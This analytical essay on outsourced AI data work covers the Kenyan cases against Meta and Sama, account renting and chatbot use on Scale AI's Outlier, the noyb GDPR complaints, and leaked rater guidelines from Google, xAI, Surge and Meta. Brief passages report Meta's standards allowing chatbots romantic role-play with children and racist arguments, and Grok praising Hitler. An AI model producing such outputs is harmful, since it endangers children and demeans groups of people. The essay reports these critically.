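In June 2023 a Kenyan labour judge found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and Sama its agent, because Meta owned the work, provided the software, set the standards and supplied the money. Nobody had shown the court the contract that divided duties between Meta and its vendors, and the judge held that without it Meta was liable for the duties that the law puts on employers. Under that approach, a client that kept its outsourcing contract secret could be held liable for those duties.

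The Court of Appeal set aside the entire ruling, including this finding, in Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024). The judge had decided disputed facts at an interim stage, before anyone could cross-examine the witnesses, and had issued orders that were final in effect. The appeal judges left the question of whether Sama was the only employer for the trial.

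Meta also lost its argument that Kenyan courts have no power over it, according to DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024). A judge then refused to suspend the case while Meta prepared an appeal to the Supreme Court, as Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports. The labour court was due to rule on 12 February 2026 in this case and an older one brought by the moderator Daniel Motaung, but postponed both rulings, according to AllAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still treated Meta's responsibility as an open question in November. By then The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

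Silva mentions no ruling that makes Google the employer of workers at its vendors GlobalLogic or Appen. According to media reports that Silva cites, GlobalLogic workers who were improving Gemini lost their jobs in 2025 after complaining about pay and conditions. Appen's American raters had earlier won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with support from the Alphabet Workers Union.

A final ruling against Meta would help a labour auditor, who would have one company to hold responsible for pay records. It would help less with provenance, since employment law doesn't usually require anyone to keep old guidelines. It also wouldn't give a private auditor a right to see anything. Supply-chain due diligence laws have a similar gap. Ahmad finds that they have dealt only with direct suppliers, and Amina's employer is not one. So far the lawsuit has been more useful as a source of public information.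 Outsiders know about SRT and the contract with Sama's parent company largely because the two sides had to describe them in court.

### Deniability or convenience?

Many critics think developers use subcontractors so they can deny responsibility. Foxglove (2023), a British group that supports the moderators, argued that outsourcing lets technology companies treat terrible working conditions as somebody else's business. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told Dias that outsourcing is a strategy that disconnects workers from their final clients.

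There are also ordinary reasons to outsource. A developer might need 300 tax lawyers for two weeks and none the week after. Meta has said that its partners employ over 15,000 content reviewers and that its review teams cover more than 50 languages, which would be hard to manage from California. Outsourcing firms already knew how to run large offices from their call-centre business. They also cost less, and Pidoux and colleagues consider low wages the main reason for moving the work to Africa. That motive is not admirable, but it differs from wanting deniability. A company that wanted to know nothing about its data workers would not normally buy about half of their vendor, so Meta's stake in Scale AI is hard to reconcile with a wish for distance, as Silva also points out.

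These reasons explain why a developer hires a vendor, but not why so little information comes with the work. For example, the need for Amharic speakers justifies recruiting in Ethiopia, but it doesn't justify advertising the job as call-centre work, which one moderator said Sama did. (Sama pointed out that its offer letter called the job content moderation.) Clients can influence their vendors' paperwork when they want to. Amazon checks whether employees of the vendors in its cloud marketplace sign NDAs, but Silva found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

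The best evidence of whether a developer subcontracted to avoid holding records would be internal documents from the time of the decision. If managers compared bids on price and language, the missing records are probably a side effect. Legal advice against receiving workers' names or pay, on the grounds that knowing them would create liability, would show that the developer meant to avoid the records. The contracts would also help, since they show whether the developer asked for records, ignored them or refused them. A refusal to receive names isn't proof on its own, because privacy law gives companies a good reason to use ID numbers. A refusal to receive average pay or the number of workers per country would be harder to explain by privacy law.

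Google dropped Appen a year after the raters' raise. This timing is weaker evidence because it is consistent with Google wanting to get rid of organised workers, wanting to pay less, or acting for the reason it gave.

A change in the law could help outsiders learn why companies outsource. If courts began to hold clients responsible for their vendors' workers, deniability would no longer protect those clients. Companies that had outsourced for deniability would probably bring the work in-house or abandon it, while those that needed particular languages or tax lawyers would probably keep their vendors and ask them for better records. Kenya might have provided such a test if the 2023 ruling had survived, although a client can also move to another country, whatever its reasons for outsourcing.

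Why Amina's task log is missing makes no difference to an auditor who needs it, but the reason does affect how hard the problem will be to fix. Contracts could require every company in a chain to use the same ID numbers and keep its records for as long as the model is in use. This would cost little compared with the work itself, so a developer that had lost track of its workers by accident would have few reasons to object.

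## Anonymous clients and anonymous workers

Even if every company in a chain used the same ID numbers, an auditor could trace a judgement only to an account. The account's owner may not have done the work, and whoever did it may not know which developer it was for. Anonymity in data work takes at least three forms, which benefit different people: workers may not know the client, developers may not know the workers, and the public may know nothing about either.

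### Workers who don't know the client

Vendors often give a project a code name, which workers see in their task queue and chat channels instead of the client's name. One example is "Project Lily", in which people read real ChatGPT prompts. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Scale AI's crowdwork platform Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, although documents indicate that Google and Meta are among them.

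Code names mainly help developers. If a rubric leaks, a competitor can't immediately tell whose next model it is for. Code names also help vendors that work for rival developers, and they make it harder for workers to offer their services directly to the client. Workers gain very little. Someone who objects to military work, for instance, can't tell which projects to refuse without knowing who ordered them. The ceiling on Scale AI's agreement with the US Department of War rose from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). It is unclear whether any of that work goes to Outlier's freelancers, who have no way to find out.

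An auditor who interviews workers on a code-named project can't tell which model their answers are about. Suppose a worker remembers that "Project Heron" had a rule against mentioning suicide hotlines. This is valuable evidence if Heron trained a chatbot that millions of people use, but almost worthless if the client abandoned the model. The vendor could easily solve this by giving the auditor a dated list of code names and clients, without telling the workers anything.

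Workers often guess who the client is. They can ask the chatbot they are rating which company made it, but the answer is sometimes wrong, partly because chatbots' training data contains text from other chatbots. An auditor should treat such a guess as a lead to verify.

There seems to be no good estimate of how many data workers know which developer they work for. The questionnaire by Pidoux and colleagues mostly reached former Sama moderators, who had worked in Meta's own software, so we can learn little from it about freelancers on Outlier. A better survey would ask workers to name the client and explain how they know, then check their answers against the vendor's list to avoid counting confident guesses as knowledge.

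### Developers who don't know the workers

Long chains of subcontractors can separate a developer from its workers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli gives an example in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*. An American company hires a Chinese platform, which hires a Japanese platform, which hires a Spanish one, which recruits people in France. Their data then goes back to the United States.

The developer avoids having to protect the workers' personal data and may find it easier to argue that it isn't their employer. The developer also can't hire away the vendor's best people, which benefits the vendor. Workers get some privacy from a very large company.

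An auditor loses less information if the delivered data includes workers' account numbers. Suppose 200 people make 10,000 judgements, but ten of them make 500 each while the others average about 26. If the vendor pools all the judgements without account numbers, the auditor can't tell this from a project in which everyone made 50. With account numbers, the auditor can find the ten prolific workers without learning anyone's name.

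Some clients watch their workers closely. Cox (2025), in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, reported that Flock, whose surveillance cameras operate in thousands of American communities, accidentally exposed a panel that tracked what its annotators were working on. The panel showed that people in the Philippines were reviewing and classifying the footage.

### Workers the public never hears about

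Flock knew about its annotators, but the people in its footage did not. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan data worker, described this kind of invisibility to AFP: "We're like ghosts. No one knows that we exist".

Companies benefit from keeping workers anonymous because their products look more automatic and few customers ask about pay. Some workers also prefer anonymity. It does little to hinder an auditor with access to the vendor's files, who can check the workforce without publishing names. But an auditor without that access has to find workers independently, which is much harder if nobody outside the vendor knows who they are.

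### Accounts that someone else uses

A vendor can keep perfect records of its accounts and still be wrong about who did the work. Outlier's pay depends on the country where a worker is registered, so a person in Nairobi can earn more through a Canadian account than through a Kenyan one. The owner of the Canadian account can rent it out for a share of the pay, or sell it.

Reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tested this market undercover. One posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number and ID. A contact calling himself Felix, who had a Kenyan number, began opening an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix hid his location with a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from someone's home. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo of the ID. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way.

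Bartolome also tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", then another $50. The reporters gave up after paying $100 and never received an account, so some sellers in this market probably cheat buyers.

For another test, the reporters advertised as "Tudor", a Romanian offering 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya discussed taking the work. One said a Canadian account owner was already giving him 50%. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, with dates, project names and the address of the proxy.

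These tests show that people trade accounts, or at least claim to, but don't measure how often. The reporters never watched anybody complete a task on a rented account. If Felix was telling the truth, he alone obtained about 3,650 accounts a year, equal to 0.4% of the more than 900,000 workers Outlier is said to have. That percentage could mislead an auditor, because many registered people probably do no work. If 2,000 rented accounts were all in use during a week when only 50,000 accounts were active, they would make up 0.2% of registered accounts but 4% of active ones.

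Renting accounts could also change what a model learns. In the earlier example of the father with violent moods, a 60/40 mix of two pools chose the cautious answer 58% of the time. Suppose people from pool 2 rented half of pool 1's accounts. The vendor's register would still show 60/40, but the real mix would be 30/70. The cautious answer would win only 49% of comparisons, so the reward model would score the blunt one slightly higher.

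Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It does catch some people. A man who said he managed a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. But an identity check at sign-up can't detect an account rental if the real owner passes the check and then hands over the password.

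### Answers that a chatbot wrote

An account's owner can also work from the approved location but have ChatGPT write the answers. The register then lists a real person who did little more than paste them in. If the developer has promised "human-written" data, that claim is false, and some of the judgement behind the new model comes from an older model.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. Using a classifier trained to recognise machine-written summaries, along with records of what people typed or pasted, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions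 about it. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

These experiments are from 2023, and summarising is a task that chatbots do well and many people find tedious. The rate among tax lawyers writing rubrics in 2026 could be much lower because they earn more, or higher because the tools are far better. So the 30% figure shows that the problem can be large but isn't a usable estimate for any current project. The problem also affects judgement tasks, as with the Brazilian fact-checkers who consulted ChatGPT. In these tasks a worker may only have to click, which leaves no writing style for a classifier to examine.

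An auditor won't learn much from disagreement rates either. Suppose two people agree on 70% of comparisons, and 30% of all judgements secretly come from a single chatbot that also agrees with people 70% of the time and always agrees with itself. Two randomly chosen judgements both come from the chatbot 9% of the time, so overall agreement rises to about 73%, a change the auditor would hardly notice.

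A detector's flags also become less reliable as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 30% of answers are machine-written, about 5% of its flags are wrong. If only 3% of answers are machine-written, about 40% of its flags are wrong. A vendor that succeeds in discouraging AI use therefore has to be more careful about punishing workers whose answers are flagged.

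### The complaints against Scale AI

Vendors have reason to check who is doing the work, because some people use rented accounts or paste in answers. European regulators are now being asked to decide how far those checks may go. On 27 October 2026, noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the group accuses the company of invasive tracking and forced biometric checks.

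The authorities in France, Italy and the Netherlands each received one complaint, and the Austrian authority received two. Each complaint is on behalf of one Outlier worker. Rijo explains that no single authority takes the lead because Scale AI has no main office in the EU. In principle, the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

noyb worked with the French legal group Intérêt à Agir, the research group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses the software workers have to use. DiPLab and Reversing.Works had published their own report, *Surveillance at Scale*, on 15 October. It draws on 35 interviews with workers in Europe, most of them university graduates, according to Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*. They earned about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than their cost of living.

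One former worker, whom Carrer calls Clara, spent two years on Outlier. The platform released tasks in batches that several people could see at once, so Clara had to click on a task before someone else did. Time spent waiting was unpaid. Workers usually had about 20 minutes per task and told the researchers that Outlier halved the pay if they took longer.

Thirty-five interviews can't show what is typical of 900,000 people. The technical findings depend less on sample size, because a page runs mostly the same code for every worker who opens it. The researchers identified 16 tracking tools and found that data went to other companies without valid consent. The recipients included social networks and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which noyb also lists as Scale AI customers. These developers may still not know who trains their models, because a vendor can use a developer's models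 in its own software.

#### Tracking

According to the complaints, Outlier runs trackers from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook while people work. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trackers send out details such as a worker's IP address and the page they are on. The evidence includes a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which shows connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms, according to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026). According to the French complaint, one of those firms, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing.

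DiPLab found that someone could use such a log to reconstruct a video of the whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters article. The complaints mention up to 19 trackers and the DiPLab report mentions 16, perhaps because different pages load different trackers.

#### Biometric checks

Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company called Persona. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Outlier repeats them without explanation. EU law forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. That consent has to be freely given, which is doubtful if workers who refuse lose the job.

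#### Access requests

Between December 2025 and May 2026, four workers sent Outlier access requests. According to the complaints, which Bot Mutiny summarises, Outlier never replied. The GDPR allows three months at most, so even the last reply was due by the end of August. Former moderators who sent similar requests to Sama and Teleperformance did receive part of their files. The grievance about unanswered requests is the most important one for an auditor, because an access request can produce a record of someone's work without the developer's help.

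#### Scale AI's response

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and workers consent to them. It told Reuters that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, keep clients' projects confidential and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data or train customers' models on it. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

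The company's own documents support part of this. According to Popular AI, Outlier's March 2026 privacy policy mentions facial measurements and tracking pixels and says that Scale AI may share personal information with advertising networks for marketing. Scale AI therefore disclosed a good deal, but the GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use of the data, which disclosure alone doesn't provide.

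The claim about consent is weaker, at least for screen monitoring. On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot about once a minute. Scale AI told Reuters that workers switch this tool on themselves. But in its August 2026 notice, the company says its legal basis for the monitoring under GDPR is "legitimate interests", not consent. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Workers may refuse the monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on those projects.

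Fraud prevention is a plausible reason for checking workers' faces, and for repeating the checks, since someone may rent out an account after sign-up. But it is a poor reason for telling TikTok or LinkedIn which page a worker has open. Marketing seems more likely, because companies commonly use trackers that send this information to measure whether their advertisements work.

noyb also wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves 7.2 minutes per task for someone who never sleeps. At 20 minutes each, 200 tasks would take almost 67 hours. Unless these were unusually short tasks, the bonus would reward people for rushing, using a chatbot or sharing an account, which are the very things that identity checks and screen monitoring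 are supposed to prevent.

This surveillance may leave little for an auditor to examine. Screenshots taken once a minute could show how long people waited without pay and whether they had ChatGPT open in another tab, though not on a phone. But Scale AI says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and video after 90 days, with some exceptions. An auditor who arrived four months later would find mostly images of workers the company had suspected of misconduct. Quick deletion protects privacy, since screenshots can include private messages. A simple log of paid and unpaid minutes would be less intrusive and more useful for a labour audit.

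### Private names and traceable workers

The best argument for keeping workers' names private is that publishing them could expose the workers to harassment. Someone who rated a few hundred answers about abortion could become a target for anyone who disliked the finished chatbot. Vendors could also retaliate against workers whose answers embarrassed them, perhaps by quietly sending those workers no more tasks.

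Political pressure is also a realistic concern. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the US State Department had sent a cable telling consular officers to check applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas for past work in fields such as content moderation and fact-checking, and to consider refusing people who had taken part in "censorship". A public list of raters would make that kind of search much easier. It could also distort the data, since raters who expect officials or strangers to read their judgements may choose whichever answer is easiest to defend.

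An auditor needs some way to connect judgements with people, but rarely needs their names. A pseudonymous record uses the same number for everything one person does, and somebody keeps a separate key that links the number to a name. The auditor can then see how much each person contributed and ask the keyholder to arrange interviews. A fully anonymous record has no key, so nobody can go back to the worker with a question. The noyb complaints resemble a pseudonymous record, because the published versions black out the workers' names but noyb knows whom it represents.

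Pseudonyms don't always hide a worker's identity. If a project has only one tax lawyer from Malta, the label "rater 306, tax lawyer, Malta" identifies that person. If the vendor holds the key linking pseudonyms to names, it can identify every worker even when the public can't. Records can protect identity better than this, depending on who holds the key and how much detail the auditor sees.

A pseudonym also identifies an account, not the person using it, so it doesn't show whether the account is rented. Interviews with account owners can help. If 10% of accounts are rented, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The auditor could show each owner a few of last week's tasks and ask how they decided. Someone who had never seen the tasks would struggle to answer, though a well-briefed owner might bluff. Owners will be more honest if the auditor can promise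 not to report individuals to the vendor.

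## What reporting and leaks have revealed

Most of what outsiders know about data workers' instructions comes from journalists, who can promise their sources confidentiality. Some workers gave reporters documents or recordings. In other cases, a reporter opened a file that a vendor had left publicly readable on the web.

### Kenyan workers for OpenAI

Data work became widely known in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, when Time published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). The article reported that OpenAI had relied on Sama's Kenyan staff to make ChatGPT less toxic. They sorted snippets of text by type of harm, such as violence or sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. Workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts set an hourly rate of $12.50, which Sama said had to cover all its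 costs. Outsiders seldom learn both what a developer paid and what the workers received.

Perrigo had already covered Sama's content moderation for Facebook when he learned that OpenAI had also been a client, according to an interview in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). His Time report drew on internal documents and conversations with four workers, and OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had worked on the filter. Sama also took on work with explicit images for another OpenAI project, whose purpose is still unknown. Sama pulled out of that project over legal concerns and cut ties with OpenAI, according to Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*.

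Perrigo described Kenyans sorting text for a filter. Someone who marks a passage as violent does not add vocabulary to the chatbot or express a preference between two answers. His reporting therefore does not show that Kenyans taught ChatGPT how to write or support the theory about "delve".

### Google's raters

Google's raters have been talking to journalists since 2023. That year, some told Bloomberg they earned as little as $14 an hour for reviewing Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

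Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes guidance for Gemini raters at the vendor GlobalLogic, which TechCrunch obtained in December 2024. Raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for instance in coding or maths. Google now told them not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field.

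A leak that includes both the old and the new rule is especially useful because an auditor can work out what the change might do. Suppose 100 raters receive answers about drug doses, and 20 of them know pharmacology. The experts notice a dangerous error 90% of the time and the others 30%. If the others skip the task, raters catch 90% of the errors. If everyone rates, they catch 42% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%). Google could avoid most of the damage by discounting the ratings with notes, but the leak didn't show whether it does. The company replied that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems work.

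*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), published in The Nation, describes a labour dispute at GlobalLogic, which then had about 1,400 raters in the United States. Generalists started at $16 an hour, while "super raters", who usually had a master's degree or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. People hired through staffing agencies earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages. Several workers spoke under their own names, and The Nation reviewed a recording of a meeting where a manager discouraged talk about money and benefits. The year before, half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers had told The Christian Science Monitor that the company didn't treat them as respected professionals.

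GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, an organiser, about four hours after its head of human resources answered his whistleblower complaint. The company declined to comment to The Nation. Google said Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was the employer and responsible for working conditions.

According to Fraizer's article, GlobalLogic told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. If two people each match an answer key 97% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree with each other about 94% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The contractors behind InstructGPT agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A 97% target therefore makes little sense for open-ended preferences unless somebody has decided in advance which answer is correct. In that case, whoever wrote the answer key has much more influence than the moderators,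 and a provenance auditor would want to see the key.

### xAI's instructions on politics

Elon Musk's company xAI hires data workers directly and calls them tutors, so when their instructions leaked, there was little doubt about whose model they were training. Business Insider reviewed internal documents in early 2025 and spoke to seven current and former employees for its article *Inside Grok's war on woke*. New tutors had to study a document with ten principles for xAI's chatbot Grok, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Current employees said the document was still in use. xAI did not respond to the reporters.

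The sample answers reveal much more about what xAI wanted than the principles alone, since hardly anyone would object to being unbiased. Each answer comes with an analysis and a verdict that it is either a shining example or a violation of the principles.

One sample question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its impact on marginalised groups may be different. xAI rated this a violation. According to the analysis, the word "however" was a problem because the yes "should have remained a hard yes". Another question was what the US government was doing about the border crisis. Grok listed government measures, and xAI also rated this a violation, because the answer left out the government's critics.

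Grok failed one test because it added a second perspective and the other because it omitted one. The verdicts can be reconciled, since one question asks for a yes or no and the other for a description of policy, but a tutor couldn't derive both from the principle "be unbiased". The person who chose the examples decided which questions have two sides, and that decision affects a model's values more than the principle does.

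The examples don't all lean the same way politically. One answer that got the top rating called the "one-drop rule", which classed anyone with a single known African ancestor as Black, antiquated and said that people had used it to perpetuate discrimination. Four workers still felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one described the result as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another worker, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, considered it "very normal work".

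xAI also ran a project on what it called political neutrality. Tutors challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism and socialism, and watched for terms like "LGBTQ+" in answers to users who hadn't brought the subject up. The project encouraged openness to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. One worker suspected that the training process for tutors was designed to weed out people with left-leaning views. If so, xAI was changing the pool as well as the rules, but an auditor would need the results of its entry tests to check.

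The leaked manual for xAI's tutors doesn't explain why Grok later praised Hitler in posts on X, in July 2025. xAI blamed a code update that was separate from the underlying model. CBS News pointed out that a chatbot's values can come from its training data, from manuals like the tutors', or from the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The manual is evidence of what xAI was trying to achieve, but the result may have been different.

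### Files that vendors left open

In June 2025, Business Insider found dozens of Scale AI's working documents on Google Docs, open to anyone with the link. They included private emails and confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). This exposed three clients in an industry that uses code names to hide client identities. Scale AI began to restrict access after the report.

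Outsiders could edit some of Scale AI's files, so a stranger could have changed a rule before the reporters saw it. To use the files as evidence, an auditor would have to compare the text with the company's own version history.

#### Surge's safety guidance

A month later, a reporter found an 83-page Surge AI document, also on Google Docs, with rules for what chatbots may say. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) quotes it at length. Contractors received the rules through DataAnnotation.Tech, the Surge subsidiary that assigns their tasks.

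Many of the rules depend on how a user phrases a question. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It may describe how companies manufacture guns but not how to print one. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda, but may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. Thomas Le Bonniec, the DiPLab sociologist, told Inc. that workers have to guess whether a user is curious or dangerous. The rule about break-ins removes some of that guessing, but it also lets a burglar get a general answer by rephrasing the question.

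Surge banned medical advice outright and told workers to prefer a "punt disclaimer" that sends the user to a professional. In the example of the father with violent moods, this would rule out the blunt answer and perhaps the cautious one. Someone who noticed a chatbot giving only the disclaimer might blame timid workers, even though they were following Surge's instructions.

The introduction says that most of the changes let chatbots do more. It also warns workers that if they mark an answer as unsafe but personally think it is fine, they may be misreading the rules or overthinking them. This gives a worker's own opinion some weight, but mainly in the permissive direction, a detail that would be lost in a summary saying only that Surge "lets workers use their judgement". Suppose a worker's opinion differs from their reading of the rules in 20 cases, and the worker is more permissive in ten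 and stricter in the other ten. The warning could remove up to ten "unsafe" labels but gives no reason to add any.

Surge also told workers to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Le Bonniec considers this a sign of "techno-solutionist" thinking built into the model, but that reads too much into the label. It sorts conversations by whether their content is dangerous, and a user who chats about an AI takeover isn't endangering anyone. Surge could have used the same label even if it was very worried about AI. Besides, nobody outside the company knows which model the rule affected, if any.

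Surge took the document down after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The document was last updated on 16 July 2024, only a year earlier, though that update may have been a small change to a much older text. Contractors can work on internal research, so the statement doesn't contradict the fact that they received the guidance, but it leaves unclear whether the guidance ever affected a client's chatbot.

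#### The list of websites

The same month, reporters found another open Surge file, a spreadsheet from its work for Anthropic of websites that workers could or couldn't use while helping to train Claude. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* lists Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine among the allowed sources, and The New York Times and Reddit among the banned ones. The spreadsheet had more than 120 allowed sites and more than 50 banned ones, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

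Nobody has published the reasons for allowing some sites and banning others. Fear of lawsuits may explain the bans, since The New York Times and Reddit have both sued AI developers. But many of the allowed sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar said they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to train on theirs. Concern about quality might explain the ban on Reddit better than the ban on the Times.

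Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement and that it had not known about the list until that day. Surge declined to comment. If Anthropic is right, the workers followed a rule that it had neither written nor seen, and an auditor with complete access to its files would not have found the list. The public learned of the list only because Surge had been careless with a link. This is the best evidence so far that an audit has to include the vendor's own instructions.

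### Meta's content standards

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's standards for chatbot behaviour. As quoted by Willison (2025) in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, they run to more than 200 pages and define what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they build and train Meta's AI products. Meta allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play with children and, as long as the wording avoided certain kinds of abuse, to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Marketing AI Institute, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was revising the rules.

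Meta's leaked standards set a minimum. Reuters reported that, according to the standards, permitted answers aren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A worker choosing between two permitted answers needs some other rule or has to decide alone. The leak shows which answers Meta was prepared to tolerate, but not which ones it rewarded.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, understands why Meta kept the document confidential but finds it frustrating, because such documents are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot is likely to behave.

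### Court papers, old work files and a data breach

Lawsuits have also revealed instructions given to workers. In court documents described in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), workers suing Scale AI in the United States gave examples of subjects they had to discuss with a chatbot, such as how to poison a person. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said it warns workers about sensitive material in advance and lets them stop a task at any time. The examples are good evidence about working conditions but much weaker evidence about the model's values, because a developer that wants its chatbot to refuse such questions also needs someone to ask them.

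In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from their current or former jobs so that OpenAI could compare its agents with human professionals. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first, and declined to comment on the report. Each contractor therefore has to decide what an employer would consider secret. The uploads also make it harder to record who produced the work. If an accountant uploads a valuation that five colleagues helped to write, a record naming the accountant as the author is wrong, and the colleagues don't know that OpenAI has their work.

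Mercor confirmed a few months later that attackers had reached its systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. A breach like this is a poor way to inform the public because thieves may obtain workers' identity documents and recorded interviews along with clients' projects, and a responsible auditor can't use stolen files.

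### What a leaked guideline leaves open

Even an authentic guideline doesn't show whether or when workers followed it, or what the developer did with their answers. The amount of missing information varies considerably from case to case.

| Instructions | Best evidence of use | Model | Record still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's rule against skipping | Internal guidance seen by TechCrunch | Gemini, version unknown | How Google treated ratings by non-experts |
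| xAI's document for tutors | Statements by current employees | Grok, version unknown | Tutors' ratings, and which ones xAI kept |
| Surge's safety guidance | Inc.'s report that contractors received it | Unknown | Projects that used it |
| Surge's list of websites | Surge's project files | Claude, version unknown | Answers that workers based on those sites |
| Meta's content standards | Meta's own confirmation | Meta's chatbots, versions unknown | Rules for choosing between permitted answers |

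Testing the finished chatbot can fill some of these gaps, but only if the rule is unusual. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of chatbots trained with Surge's burglary rule refuse the first question and answer the second, and that 80% of other chatbots do the same. This behavior would then raise the odds that a chatbot was trained with Surge's rule by a factor of only 1.2 (95/80). xAI's "hard yes" would be a better test. If 60% of chatbots trained with that rule give an unqualified yes and only 5% of others do, an unqualified yes raises the odds by a factor of 12.

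A match still wouldn't prove that the workers caused the behaviour, because a developer can also give the manual to an AI grader, as CBS News explains, or put the rule in the system prompt.

### Research by workers and unions

Unlike journalists, who mostly look for a story, researchers who work with data workers can ask everyone the same questions or spend months on one workplace. The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues, takes the second approach. It began in 2024 with 15 data workers from several countries, including Kenya, Venezuela and Germany, who joined as community researchers. They investigated their own workplaces and chose how to present the results, for example as an essay, podcast or film. The project's name and idea come from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

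Someone who has done the job for years knows which unwritten rules to ask about, and colleagues may be more open with them than with a stranger. The inquiry is therefore a good way to find problems that an auditor hadn't thought of. It can't show how common those problems are, because the 15 participants weren't chosen at random and each studied something different.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American workers. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and most were not paid for that time. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours, three additional unpaid hours would reduce effective pay to about $13.60 an hour.

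No public list of American data workers exists from which to draw a random sample, and this survey probably has the same bias towards unhappy workers as the African union's questionnaire. The 15 interviews help to explain the answers but do not correct this bias. Even a random sample of 160 people would give each percentage a margin of error of up to about 8 points. The study is decent evidence that unpaid waiting is widespread in the United States, but weak evidence of its exact extent. Like the inquiry, it concerns labour much more than the content of guidelines.

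### Reporting as a substitute for an audit

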